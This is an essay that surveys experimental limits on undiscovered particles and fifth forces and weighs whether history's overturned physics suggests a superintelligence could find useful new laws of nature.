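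When physicists were planning LEP, the best limit allowed about 6,000 kinds of light neutrino, according to *The third family of neutrinos* (2018). LEP measured the number as 2.9840 ± 0.0082. A fourth kind would have lowered the peak in visible collisions by about an eighth, a drop too large to miss. *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP* (2019) corrected the calculation physicists used to work out how many collisions LEP produced, and arrived at 2.9963 ± 0.0074, which removed most of the small shortfall below three.

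Two standard deviations above the corrected figure is 3.011, so any Z decays into unknown invisible particles occur at no more than about one per cent of the rate for a single kind of neutrino. Decay rates depend on the square of the coupling, so a light particle could still go undetected if it coupled to the Z about a tenth as strongly as a neutrino does, but it would be even harder to use than a neutrino.

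Carroll concludes more broadly that there are no unknown particles lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV that interact with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. The LEP count covers only particles that the Z can decay into. If X interacted with electrons through some other carrier, the Z might hardly ever produce it. Physicists look for such particles in other collisions, where a lone photon or spray of particles seems to recoil from nothing, and so far they haven't found any. Carroll's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on all of those searches as well as the LEP count.

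### Particles already around us

Neutrinos are everywhere but rarely interact with matter. Carroll estimates that about 10²¹ of them cross a human body in a lifetime and that roughly one interacts with it. Both numbers look too low. His figure for their flow, ten trillion per square centimetre per second, implies around 10²⁶ crossings, and scaling down from the underground detectors that count neutrinos from the Sun gives a few thousand interactions. Even a few thousand in a lifetime is negligible, because the radioactive potassium and carbon in a human body produce several thousand decays every second. An ambient particle would have to interact far more readily than a neutrino to be of much use, and if such a particle were light enough to make in a collider, experiments should have found it by now.

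A particle heavier than about 10¹¹ eV might be out of a collider's reach, but such particles must be rare. Astronomers infer from the motions of stars that the dark matter in our neighbourhood has a density of about 3 × 10¹¹ eV per litre. Any unknown stable particles have to fit within that total, so there can be at most about three particles of mass 10¹¹ eV in each litre. A litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so there would be at most about one such particle for every 10²⁵ molecules of water.

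Dark matter could in principle supply useful power, although Carroll finds it hard to imagine particles this dilute mattering to everyday life. The Sun carries us through it at about 230 kilometres per second, so if you could catch all the dark matter that came past and turn all its mass into energy, you would collect about 11 watts per square metre. That is roughly a hundredth of full sunlight, but people would still build collectors if they could catch the particles, which is the main difficulty.

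LUX-ZEPLIN, a detector in a former gold mine in South Dakota, uses about seven tonnes of liquid xenon to look for the faint flash a dark-matter particle would produce if it hit an atom. In December 2025, its team reported no dark matter in 417 days of data, although the detector did pick up neutrinos from the Sun. If dark-matter particles have a mass of 40 billion eV, around 10¹⁷ cross the tank every year and at most a handful hit anything. A confirmed signal would be a major discovery in physics, but the collisions would provide engineers with only a few thousand electronvolts of energy each, a few times a year.

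### How a light field becomes a fifth force

A field can produce a noticeable force even if nobody could hope to detect its particles one at a time. Nobody has detected a graviton, the particle that should carry gravity, but the pulls of all the atoms in the Earth add up to a force that holds you to the floor. An undiscovered *fifth force* could add up in the same way.

Physicists usually describe it as a correction to the gravitational energy of two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

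V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r) × (1 + αe^(−r/λ))

G is Newton's constant and α is the strength of the new force compared with gravity. Beyond the range λ, the exponential makes the force fade away. In centimetres, λ is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ divided by the carrier's mass in electronvolts. A carrier of one electronvolt has a range of 0.2 micrometres, about a five-hundredth of the width of a hair, and a massless carrier has an infinite range.

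Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, list the kind of experiment that sets the tightest limit at each distance. From a metre down to about a micrometre, it is the torsion balance, which Henry Cavendish used to measure gravity in 1798. Lee, Adelberger and colleagues (2020), in *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law*, hung a platinum disc 5.5 centimetres across from a long wire and rotated a second disc close to it. Both discs had patterns of holes, so the rotating one tugged the other back and forth at known frequencies. The gap between them was as small as 52 micrometres, and it contained a gold-coated foil to block electric forces. (An earlier version of the apparatus had given hints of some error that the team couldn't track down, so they didn't publish that result.)

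Newton's law fitted the new data very well, so any extra force as strong as gravity must have a range below 38.6 micrometres. Tan, Du and colleagues (2020), using a different torsion balance in China, set a limit of 48 micrometres.

| Range of the force | Mass of its carrier | Largest strength allowed, compared with gravity | Compared with the electric force between two protons |
|---|---|---|---|
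| 1 millimetre | 0.0002 eV | 0.001 | 10⁻³⁹ |
| 100 micrometres | 0.002 eV | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 1 micrometre | 0.2 eV | 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| 2 nanometres | 100 eV | 4 × 10¹⁰ (from neutron stars) | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 0.1 nanometres, the size of an atom | 2,000 eV | 10³⁰ (from atomic spectra) | 10⁻⁶ |

The figures for one millimetre and one micrometre are Carroll's. The figure for 100 micrometres comes from *Ringdown bounds and spectral density limits from GWTC-3* (2026), which summarises the torsion-balance results.

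Below a few micrometres, known forces make a new one hard to detect. The main one is the Casimir effect, an attraction between closely spaced surfaces caused by quantum fluctuations of the electromagnetic field. Ma, Takhistov and Iizuka (2026), in *Casimir Geometry as a Probe of Short Range Forces*, point out that it acts mostly on surfaces, while a fifth force would depend on the bulk of the material, so comparing objects of different shapes can separate the two. At still shorter distances, slow neutrons are better probes because they carry no charge. *Constraining Yukawa-type interaction and coupling constant of axionlike particles to nucleons* (2025) derived new limits between 1 and 15 nanometres from argon atoms passing through a tiny grating, but the neutron limits are still stronger.

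The biggest recent improvement in the limits on new forces came from astronomy. Protons and neutrons constantly collide inside a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star. If a new force acted on them, the collisions would produce the particles that carry it, and these would escape and take heat with them. *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling* (Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues, 2025) compared simulations of this heat loss with five neutron stars a few hundred thousand years old, and found no sign that the stars were cooling too fast. Old, cold stars are especially useful for this test because their normal cooling by neutrinos has dropped off much more than cooling by the new particles would have.

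This limits a force with a range of two nanometres to at most 4 × 10¹⁰ times the strength of gravity. Gravity between particles is so weak that, even at that limit, the force would be only about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ times as strong as the electric force between two protons. The bound is the tightest available at atomic distances, far below the laboratory figure in the table. It could be off by a factor of about five because nobody knows exactly how nucleons interact at such densities.

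The neutron-star argument assumes that the force's carrier has no spin and couples to protons and neutrons. A force that acted only on muons, heavy relatives of the electron, would be much harder to test on Earth, and of little use to an engineer, because ordinary matter contains hardly any muons. Neutron stars contain plenty, and *Neutron Star Bounds on Muonic Fifth Forces from Picometer to Meter Scales* (2026) uses these stars to limit such forces too.

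A more serious gap is that some theories include *screened* forces, which are weaker inside dense matter than in near-vacuum, so a neutron star is a bad place to look for them. Laboratory tests still apply, but their results have to be worked out separately for each theory, so the table doesn't cover them. As with Carroll's non-local forces, you would need the right arrangement of matter and empty space to see much of an effect.

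### The leading anomalies

For about twenty years, the best-known hint of a new particle came from the muon's magnetism. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and particles that flicker in and out of existence around it change the magnet's strength by about one part in a thousand. Unknown particles would contribute too, and in most theories the muon is about 43,000 times more sensitive to them than the electron. Experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured a value that eventually stood about 3.5 standard deviations from the prediction.

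Fermilab, near Chicago, then repeated the experiment with better equipment. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that agrees with Brookhaven's, with a precision of 127 parts per billion. But the prediction changed when an international group of theorists published a new consensus value in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025). *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025) gives the measured value as 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 and the predicted value as 116,592,033 ± 62, in units of 10⁻¹¹. These differ by about 0.6 standard deviations, so the measurement and the prediction now agree within their uncertainties.

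The prediction of the muon's magnetism is still about four times less precise than the measurement, so an undiscovered particle could have an effect within that uncertainty. But even the old discrepancy between them was only about three parts in a billion of the muon's magnetism, and muons last two millionths of a second. The discrepancy would have helped physicists decide where to look for a new particle, but it would have had no engineering use.

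Claims of light new bosons are more interesting here, because a light boson can carry a force between ordinary atoms. Physicists can look for signs of one in the colours of light that atoms absorb. Isotopes of an element differ only in their number of neutrons, which shifts each colour slightly. If you plot the shifts of one colour against those of another, called a King plot, the points should lie almost exactly on a straight line. A boson that carried a force between electrons and neutrons would bend the line.

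The line for ytterbium bends. *Orders-of-magnitude improvement in precision spectroscopy of an inner-shell orbital clock transition* (2025) shows the range of boson masses and strengths that would fit the bend if a boson caused it. But the shape of a nucleus can also bend the line. *Precision Isotope-Shift Measurement of the ¹S₀ ↔ ³P₂ Transition* (2026) found that no single boson fits all the ytterbium data, although one could still contribute alongside nuclear effects. *Comprehensive Inclusion of Higher-order Ca⁺ Isotope Shifts in the King's Plot* (2025) used calcium to tighten the limit on such a boson about tenfold.

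Murata and colleagues use the isotope results to set an upper limit on the force's strength of about 10²⁹ times that of gravity. Between an electron and a neutron, a force at this limit would be less than a ten-billionth as strong as the electric pull between an electron and a proton. If a boson of this kind were confirmed, it would carry a fifth force in every atom on Earth, but the force would be too weak to change how chemists make anything.

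Another candidate, X17, would have a mass of about 17 million eV. Physicists in Debrecen, Hungary, proposed it in 2016 after seeing an odd pattern in the decays of excited beryllium nuclei. A test of the claim by the MEG II experiment in Switzerland, reported in 2024, found no signal. Results from the PADME experiment in Italy, reported in 2025, showed a slight excess of events at about the right mass, but it was too small to count as evidence. A force carried by a particle that heavy would have a range of about 10⁻¹⁴ metres, roughly the width of a large nucleus. If X17 exists, it might slightly change some nuclear reactions, but its force couldn't reach from one atom to the next.

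Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, may be changing over time. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies with an instrument in Arizona, reported hints of this at between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars it included. Physicists normally want five before claiming a discovery. If the hints hold up, dark energy is probably a field rather than a constant, and fields can exert forces. The possibility of such a force is one reason to test gravity at short distances, since the density of dark energy corresponds to a length of about 85 micrometres.

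Dark energy is too thinly spread to be a useful source of power. Lee and colleagues give its density as 3,800 eV per cubic centimetre, so a cubic kilometre of space contains about 0.6 joules, enough to lift an apple about 60 centimetres. Nobody knows how to extract that energy.

### Is "too weak to notice" the same as "too weak to use"?

Carroll thinks the particles still to be found will have no practical use, because they will either need enormous accelerators or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate. He suggests that the pion, discovered in 1947, was the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a use in technology.

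Neutrinos are a partial counterexample. In 2012 physicists at Fermilab used a beam of them to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock, at about one bit every ten seconds. This was a very poor way to send a message, but it worked because neutrinos interact so weakly that they can pass through rock. An interaction too weak to notice is therefore not necessarily too weak to use, which leaves open how far an ingenious designer could get.

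A single electron is a negligible magnet, but a lump of iron in which trillions of them line up can lift a car. Adding up many small pushes in this way wouldn't give a designer a fifth force stronger than the limits in the table allow, because those limits, apart from the ones from atoms and stars, already come from lumps of metal in which every atom contributes.

Suppose a force that the limits still allow has a range of one micrometre and a strength of 10⁹ times gravity. The formula that Ma and colleagues use gives a pull of about 6 billionths of a newton between two thick gold plates, each one square centimetre, held a micrometre apart. The Casimir effect between the same plates is about twenty times stronger than the new force. If you connect the plates to a one-volt battery, the electric pull is about 80,000 times stronger than the new force. Using bigger plates or stacking thousands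 of them would increase the electric pull just as much, so the battery would always be the better choice.

A fifth force might pass through a metal box that blocks radio, but gravity does too, and at ranges of a millimetre or more it is at least a thousand times stronger than any fifth force that experiments allow. Anyone trying to smuggle a signal out of a sealed box this way could therefore use gravity instead, by moving a weight inside it.

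If a particle scatters off N atoms and nothing records which atom it hit, the quantum amplitudes for the individual atoms add before they are squared, so the scattering rate grows as N² instead of N. With a trillion atoms, that would make the rate a trillion times higher. In the 1980s the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed that a stiff sapphire crystal could catch neutrinos this way, but other physicists disputed his theory, and experimenters who looked for the effect didn't find it. The N² rule holds across a large object only when the particle gives it an extremely gentle nudge, because a harder one would disturb some atoms and not others. The rule does work for the neutrons inside a single nucleus, and physicists have used it to build much smaller neutrino detectors.

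Small pushes can get a heavy swing moving if they are timed well, an effect called resonance. Chen, Tham and colleagues used it to look for a fifth force in *Stronger limits on hypothetical Yukawa interactions in the 30-8000 nm range* (2014). They glued a gold-coated sphere to a tiny plate that naturally rocked about 307 times a second, and held it over a rotating disc made of alternating gold and silicon sectors. A layer of gold covered the whole disc, so the Casimir force was nearly the same everywhere, but a fifth force would pull harder over the denser gold sectors. The outermost ring had 300 sectors, so at about one turn per second, a fifth force would pull on the plate at its natural frequency. The plate responded thousands of times more strongly to a pull at that frequency than to a steady one. They found no fifth force, and improved earlier limits by as much as a thousandfold.

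Resonance is very useful for detecting a force but a poor way to get work out of it, because it increases the motion without increasing the force. The power a force delivers is still the force times the speed, so to get one watt from the 6 billionths of a newton between the gold plates, you would have to move a plate at more than half the speed of light.

The same problem affects searches for axions, a proposed form of dark matter made of extremely light particles. These experiments combine addition and resonance. A metal cavity sits inside a powerful magnet, and when its natural frequency matches the axions' mass, some axions should turn into microwaves. The expected power is around 10⁻²³ watts. A cleverer design might raise that a great deal, but it would have to rise by many orders of magnitude to reach the 11 watts per square metre that the dark matter carries.

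**Sensing** seems to me harder to dismiss than the other two, because a sensor only has to extract information, and ordinary electronics can then do something powerful with it.

In *Optomechanical vector sensing of new forces at 6 micron separation* (2024), Venugopalan, Hardy and colleagues floated glass beads less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide in a laser beam. With one second of averaging, they could detect a force of about 10⁻¹⁷ newtons, around a thousandth of the weight of a bacterium. *Field-Tunable Meissner-Levitated Ferromagnetic Microsphere Sensor for Cryogenic Casimir and Short-Range Gravity Tests* (2026) proposes floating a magnetic bead above a superconductor to measure forces even more precisely.

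In both cases the difficulty is telling the new force apart from everything else. Stray light was the main problem for the glass beads, but vibration and leftover electric fields were nearly as bad. Using a feeble force as a trigger would be difficult for the same reason. You could balance a device so finely that the force would set it off, but the vibration from something like a passing lorry would usually set it off first.

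Particles that pass through almost everything would be the most valuable for sensing, as neutrinos illustrate. A nuclear submarine can hide from sonar, but antineutrinos from its reactor still escape. A detector containing 100,000 tonnes of water, 100 kilometres from a 200-megawatt reactor, would catch about two of them a day, mixed in with those from every nuclear power station in the region. A superintelligence could design better electronics and filter out more of the background, but it would still need roughly that much water to catch two a day.

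## Does the history of overturned physics weaken that confidence?

Many people distrust arguments like these because physicists have been confident before. Carroll, in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, admits that physicists are infamous for announcing that they have nearly figured everything out, only to get a shock soon afterwards. The historical argument, a version of what philosophers call the pessimistic induction, goes roughly like this:

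1. In earlier ages, the best-informed people believed that they knew the basic laws of nature.
2. They were wrong, and people with better laws later built things the earlier experts would have thought impossible.
3. The present doesn't differ from those ages in any way that matters.
4. So physicists today are probably wrong too, and someone with better laws could build things that they think impossible.

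This argument is appealing partly because you can accept it without knowing any physics. But its premises are claims about history, and the actual history is messier than the popular version.

### Did earlier physicists think they had finished?

People who make this argument often quote Albert Michelson, the American physicist famous for his measurements of light. He gave a speech titled *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science* in July 1894, at the dedication of the University of Chicago's new physics laboratory. He said it was "never safe to affirm" that physics had no more marvels in store, but that physicists had probably settled "most of the grand underlying principles", and he expected progress to come mainly from applying them rigorously. He was arguing for precise measurement, and he added that "an eminent physicist" expected to find future truths in the sixth place of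 decimals.

In the bolder version that people usually quote, "the more important fundamental laws and facts of physical science have all been discovered", and the chance of anyone ever replacing them is "exceedingly remote". Michelson wrote this in a 1903 book. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch attributed it to the 1894 speech, and an essay on the blog Nintil repeated the error from his book until a reader pointed out the speech's more cautious wording.

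Even in the 1903 passage, Michelson goes on to say that most laws have apparent exceptions, and that studying these exceptions leads to new laws. His examples include Neptune and the gas argon, which Lord Rayleigh discovered because nitrogen taken from the air weighed slightly too much.

Millikan (1938), in *Biographical Memoir of Albert Abraham Michelson*, guessed that the eminent physicist was Lord Kelvin, and recalled that Michelson later reproached himself bitterly for repeating the remark about decimals. He was perhaps too hard on himself, since some of the best early evidence for general relativity was an error in the eighth decimal place. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, so the 43 arcseconds a century that Newton's laws couldn't explain amount to about one part in twelve million of its motion. Michelson credited Einstein's theory with explaining the error in a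 1927 book, excerpted in Today in Science History's *A.A. Michelson Quotes*.

Some physicists were complacent. In the 1870s the Munich professor Philipp von Jolly advised Max Planck, who later started quantum theory, against studying physics because only a few holes remained to fill. But the historian Helge Kragh writes in *A Sense of Crisis* (2012) that the belief that physics was essentially complete was "hardly the generally held view". In 1900 Kelvin himself gave a lecture on two "clouds" over the physics of his day. One was that nobody could detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. The other was that the theory of gases seemed to need atoms without internal parts, while the light that atoms gave off suggested they had a complicated structure.

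Many physicists of the 1890s were looking for a revolution. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to build science on energy, without atoms, and others hoped to explain matter as a structure in the ether. Both programmes failed, and the revolution came from relativity and quantum theory instead.

The first premise is therefore only partly true, but the induction can hold without it. Whatever physicists around 1900 believed about their laws, those laws were badly wrong about atoms, and nobody guessed what would replace them.

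### Rutherford, Szilard and the atom

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is the other favourite example. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with our present knowledge" and present means was talking moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the sentence with this qualification, but newspapers tended to drop it. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported only that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford was still partly wrong, though, because he also said that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale.

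He had a good reason. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million eV. If each proton needed about 400,000 eV to reach the target at a useful speed, at least one in forty would have had to split a nucleus for the process to release as much energy as it used. Far fewer than one in a million did. Rutherford had also once reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet."

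Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Soon afterwards, while waiting at a traffic light, he thought of a way round the problem. Rutherford's laboratory had discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and they can enter a nucleus without an accelerator. If a nucleus of some element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. After eighty doublings, about 10²⁴ nuclei would be splitting, which is roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

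Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element to use. He suspected beryllium, because an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. A colleague recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Szilard tried beryllium and it didn't work. He then hoped to test all 92 elements, but other physicists showed little enthusiasm.

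In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without realising. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified the fragments in Berlin in December 1938. Within months, teams in New York and Paris found that each split gave off more than one new neutron. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech. In 1972, French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago.

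### Was fission an unknown law?

In 1933 nobody had a theory of the force that holds a nucleus together. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission without such a theory, within weeks of its discovery, by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, while electric repulsion between its protons pushes it apart.

Splitting a drop into two equal halves raises its surface energy by 26% and lowers its repulsion energy by 37%. In a uranium nucleus, the surface energy is about 680 million eV and the repulsion energy about 970 million eV. Splitting the nucleus therefore adds roughly 180 million eV of surface energy and removes 360 million eV of repulsion energy. The net release is about 180 million eV, close to the measured value of about 200 million.

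You can work out the size of both effects from the masses of nuclei, which the physicist Francis Aston had been measuring since about 1920. So the energy of fission was largely an unknown consequence of behaviour physicists had already measured, though they didn't know the underlying law.

If Rutherford had given his speech two years earlier, in 1931, Szilard's scheme would have depended on a particle nobody had found, the neutron. Science News' *How matter’s hidden complexity unleashed the power of nuclear physics* recounts that people a century ago believed matter consisted only of electrons and protons. The neutron's discovery led to a new source of power within about ten years, which supports the induction better than the "moonshine" remark does.

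People did foresee the effect, however. In 1903 Rutherford's former collaborator Frederick Soddy called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", waiting for a suitable detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Soddy later estimated that a pound of matter might equal 150 tons of dynamite, but the true figure for a pound of uranium that splits completely is nearer 8,000 tons. Badash and colleagues found that scientists had debated atomic energy for four decades and were still astonished by fission. They had long known roughly what an atomic bomb would do but not how anyone could build one.

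### Could every age have said the same?

Defenders of the Core Theory dispute the third premise. They point out that an effective field theory, unlike Newton's laws, comes with a stated range of validity.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow questions that confidence in *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he co-writes. He asks whether leading minds at many times in history could have said that they understood the physics of everyday life. The ancient Greeks probably believed they did, and so did physicists after Newton. But everyday life changes, and Fortnow's now includes satellite navigation, which needs corrections from relativity, and computer chips, which needed other scientific advances. He suggests that everyday life might include a teleporter if people knew more physics.

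This is a good objection to anyone who defines "everyday" by what people currently do. Carroll defines it by energy per particle, so new technology is less likely to fall outside his claim. Computer chips and navigation satellites are both within his range, although neither existed when physicists worked out the laws they depend on. In 1900, physicists had no working laws for the inside of an atom, and every solid object consists of atoms, so engineers were already working with matter that the old laws could not fully describe. Physicists today expect failures at much higher energies, in very strong gravity, or in particles that barely interact with ordinary matter.

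Carroll also argues that the gaps in physics were easy to see in 1900, such as what powers the Sun and why tables are solid. A reply on the website Science 2.0 argues that some gaps become visible only in hindsight. A nineteenth-century physicist saw nothing strange about a solid table, because only someone who knows what is inside an atom can see that its solidity needs explaining.

Carroll's two examples are different. The Sun was a known problem at the time, because Kelvin had calculated that if it shone by shrinking under its own gravity, it could have lasted only some tens of millions of years, and geologists needed a much longer span. But the reply is right about tables, which became a serious puzzle only after Rutherford discovered the nucleus in 1911. The laws of the day implied that an orbiting electron should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus in about a hundred-billionth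 of a second.

The Science 2.0 reply suggests that there is a gap like that today in the arrow of time, the fact that eggs break but don't unbreak. Physicists trace this to the unusually orderly state of the early universe, and nobody knows why the universe started that way. Carroll agrees that this is a mystery but puts the Big Bang outside everyday experience. An explanation would be a great discovery, but it wouldn't obviously change our predictions of how the molecules in an egg behave today. The solidity of tables was different because the old equations gave the wrong answer for a single atom, whereas the present ones are right for simple atoms to many decimal places.

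Defenders also reply that new theories keep the successes of old ones. Einstein replaced the force of gravity with curved space-time, yet cannonballs still land where Newton's laws predict, and engineers used those laws to send people to the Moon. Some limits set by old theories have lasted too. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine while believing that heat was a fluid. Physicists have since discarded that idea and much else, but no heat engine has exceeded his limit.

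This reply supports trusting old predictions, but it doesn't rule out new devices. Newton's mechanics still works for cannonballs, yet engineers used quantum mechanics to build the laser. Chemists believed that one element can't turn into another. That still holds for chemical reactions, but in the early 1900s Rutherford and Soddy showed that radioactive elements do it by themselves. A new law can agree with every successful prediction of the old one and still make a great deal possible under conditions where nobody had tested the old law.

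### Have useful discoveries dried up?

If the induction worked for technology, you would expect newly discovered particles and forces to keep leading to new machines. Carroll claims that the pion was arguably the last to do so, and the dates mostly support him.

| Discovery | Year | An early practical use |
|---|---|---|
| Positron | 1932 | Medical imaging, from the 1950s |
| Neutron | 1932 | Nuclear reactor, 1942 |
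| Muon | 1936 | Looking for chambers in a pyramid, 1960s |
| Pion | 1947 | Trials of cancer treatment, from the 1970s |
| Antineutrino | 1956 | Monitoring nuclear reactors, from the 1980s |
| The weak force treats left and right differently | 1957 | Measuring magnetism inside materials, from the 1970s |
| Quarks | 1968 | None |
| W and Z bosons | 1983 | None |
| Higgs boson | 2012 | None |

The pion is a weak example of a useful particle, because the cancer trials ended without pions becoming a standard treatment. Later discoveries are better counterexamples. In 1957 physicists found that decaying muons emit positrons more often in one direction along the muon's spin than in the other. Materials scientists now fire muons into superconductors and battery materials, where magnetic fields turn the spins, and measure the fields from the directions of the positrons. This technique depends on a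 rule of nature that nobody knew in 1947, so Carroll's date is at least ten years too early. But the muons and antineutrinos in the table are all used for the same purpose, to carry information out of places that are hard to see into.

The blank entries are weaker evidence than they look, because uses can take a long time to appear. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and it had little practical use until engineers built satellite navigation in the 1970s. The satellites' clocks run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, which would throw positions off by kilometres if engineers didn't correct for it. The Higgs boson was discovered only fourteen years ago. The better reason to expect no use for it is that making one takes an enormous machine and it decays almost at once.

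People who work with known laws report the same pattern. Wilczek, in MIT Physics' *Have We Come to the End of Physics?*, writes that physicists knew all the principles behind twenty-first-century technology by the 1950s. Phillips (2024), in *The future of physics*, puts the date at about 1930 for his own field, the physics of atoms and light. He later shared a Nobel Prize for using lasers to cool atoms, so there was still more to discover without new fundamental laws. He also expects fundamental changes in physics.

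The Nintil essay's author is about 90% confident that nobody will discover any more useful physics at the fundamental level, where useful means people can apply it to something other than learning more physics. The main argument is a thought experiment about taking away past discoveries. If you took away the discovery of the Higgs boson or quarks, nothing around you would disappear. Without general relativity you would lose satellite navigation, without quantum mechanics lasers and modern electronics, and without classical physics almost everything.

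The comparison is a little unfair, because people have had longer to find uses for older discoveries, and later technology builds on them. The essay also gives Michelson too much credit by suggesting that his claim, charitably interpreted, has held up because relativity and quantum mechanics amount to tiny effects. That is reasonable for relativity in daily life, but chemistry and solid objects would not exist without quantum mechanics. The 90% is a considered guess, not a calculated result, and a 10% chance of useful new laws might not reassure someone worried about superintelligence.

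### Deutsch's case and Wilczek's forecast

Deutsch would reject the 90%. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that scientific theories are guesses that have survived criticism so far. They all contain errors, and correcting those errors always exposes new problems, so discovery has no natural end. Nobody can foresee what future theories will contain, because predicting a theory in detail would require already having it. He also argues that someone with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid.

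The Nintil essay replies that people can still make educated guesses, for example that no future theory will show the Moon to be made of cheese. It also points out that knowledge can grow without limit while the range of what is possible stays the same. Both replies seem right to me. Deutsch gives good reasons to expect endless discovery, but his argument doesn't establish how much of it will concern the behaviour of ordinary matter. His examples of recent progress come from cosmology, and nobody has used those discoveries to build anything.

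Deutsch's views also give believers in strong uncontainability only partial support, because he thinks people can in principle understand any explanation that any other mind can. In his view, a superintelligence might invent its equivalent of the air conditioner long before we would, but we could learn how it worked.

Wilczek has tried to forecast physics in detail, and he knows how badly this can go. He points out that Isaac Newton attached a list of speculations to his *Opticks* in 1718, and that other scientists had answered or moved past most of them within a century. In *How Physics Will Change—and Change the World—in 100 Years*, he says that nobody in 1915 could have anticipated modern physics. But he thinks a physicist from fifty years ago would be much less lost today, and one from twenty-five years ago would catch up quickly. If he is right, fundamental surprises in physics have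 become much less frequent.

Over the next century, he expects experimenters to find supersymmetric partners (a heavier twin for each known particle) and to observe many proton decays. In technology, he expects computers to replace much of the laboratory work in designing materials and drugs. He also predicts that physicists will handle nuclei as skilfully as they now handle atoms, which would allow very dense energy storage, and that self-reproducing machines will turn deserts into giant computers. He bases these extraordinary technologies on the Core Theory, not on the particles he hopes to see discovered.

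Wilczek's earlier forecast was mostly wrong about new laws but right about working out the consequences of a known one, which gives some idea of how far to trust him. In *Future Summary* (2001), he looked ten to fifteen years ahead and expected physicists to find Higgs particles, "superpartners galore", proton decay and the identity of dark matter. They found only a Higgs boson. He also predicted that they would calculate the difference in mass between the proton and the neutron from the known theory of quarks, which they had done by 2015.

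Other experts have erred by expecting too much new physics. Woit (2020), in *Contemplating the End of Physics*, recalls that in 1996 the leading theorists David Gross and Edward Witten promised new revolutions and said that experiments would soon test supersymmetry. They were answering the journalist John Horgan, who had argued that the search for fundamental laws was reaching its limits. The past thirty years have supported Horgan's view more than theirs.

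### What the induction still supports

The history of overturned physics gives good reason to expect new fundamental laws, and Carroll expects them too. It also gives some reason for humility about quantum mechanics and relativity, which are only about a century old and are the basis of the whole case for effective field theory.

This history is much weaker evidence about whether a new law would be useful. Someone who knew only the dates, and no physics, could use Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that after n years without an event, the chance that the next m years will also pass without it is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Carroll's date of 1947 makes n equal to 79, so the chance of another century without a useful new law is 80/180, or 44%. Starting from 1957 lowers it to 41%. This estimate is crude, and a superintelligence might search much faster than people have, but the dates alone can't justify anything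 like 90% confidence. The rest has to come from the physics, including the collider results, the limits on new forces and the stated range of the theory.

Experts have a much worse record when they say that *known* ingredients can't do something. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in a 1906 book that no combination of known substances, known machinery and known forces could make a practical machine for flying people long distances. In October 1905, Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles over a field in Ohio, in a machine of wood and cloth with a petrol engine.

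## Could a machine use physics beyond everyday energies?

Carroll defined his everyday regime by human experience, and a superintelligence wouldn't have to stay inside it. Engineers already build machines that operate outside it, such as the Large Hadron Collider. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ eV per particle, so a machine would have to go well past that energy to encounter new physics.

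Besides the cost of the accelerators, Carroll points out that any new heavy particles would decay within zeptoseconds (a zeptosecond is 10⁻²¹ seconds). Physical obstacles like this one matter more than cost, which is a weak obstacle for a system that might run its own factories.

### What higher energies cost

The metal cavities in an ordinary accelerator give a proton about 3 × 10⁷ electronvolts (eV) of energy for every metre it travels. The Planck energy, at which gravity between single particles should become as strong as the other forces, is 1.2 × 10²⁸ eV. A straight accelerator with these cavities would have to be about 40,000 light-years long to reach that energy, nearly half the width of the Milky Way.

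New physics may start at much lower energies, and Weinberg's guess went as low as 10²⁴ eV. Stronger fields would also shorten the machine in proportion. Brooks (2018), in *Potential and Issues for Future Accelerators and Ultimate Colliders*, lists the fields that various methods can provide, and *High-energy Particle Colliders* (2014) adds an unproven scheme for sending particles through the channels between the atoms of a crystal.

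| Method | Volts per metre | Length to reach 10²⁴ eV | Length to reach the Planck energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cavities, typical | 3 × 10⁷ | 3.5 light-years | 43,000 light-years |
| Metal cavities, at their best | 10⁸ | 1 light-year | 13,000 light-years |
| Plasma, at its best | 10¹¹ | 10 billion km | 13 light-years |
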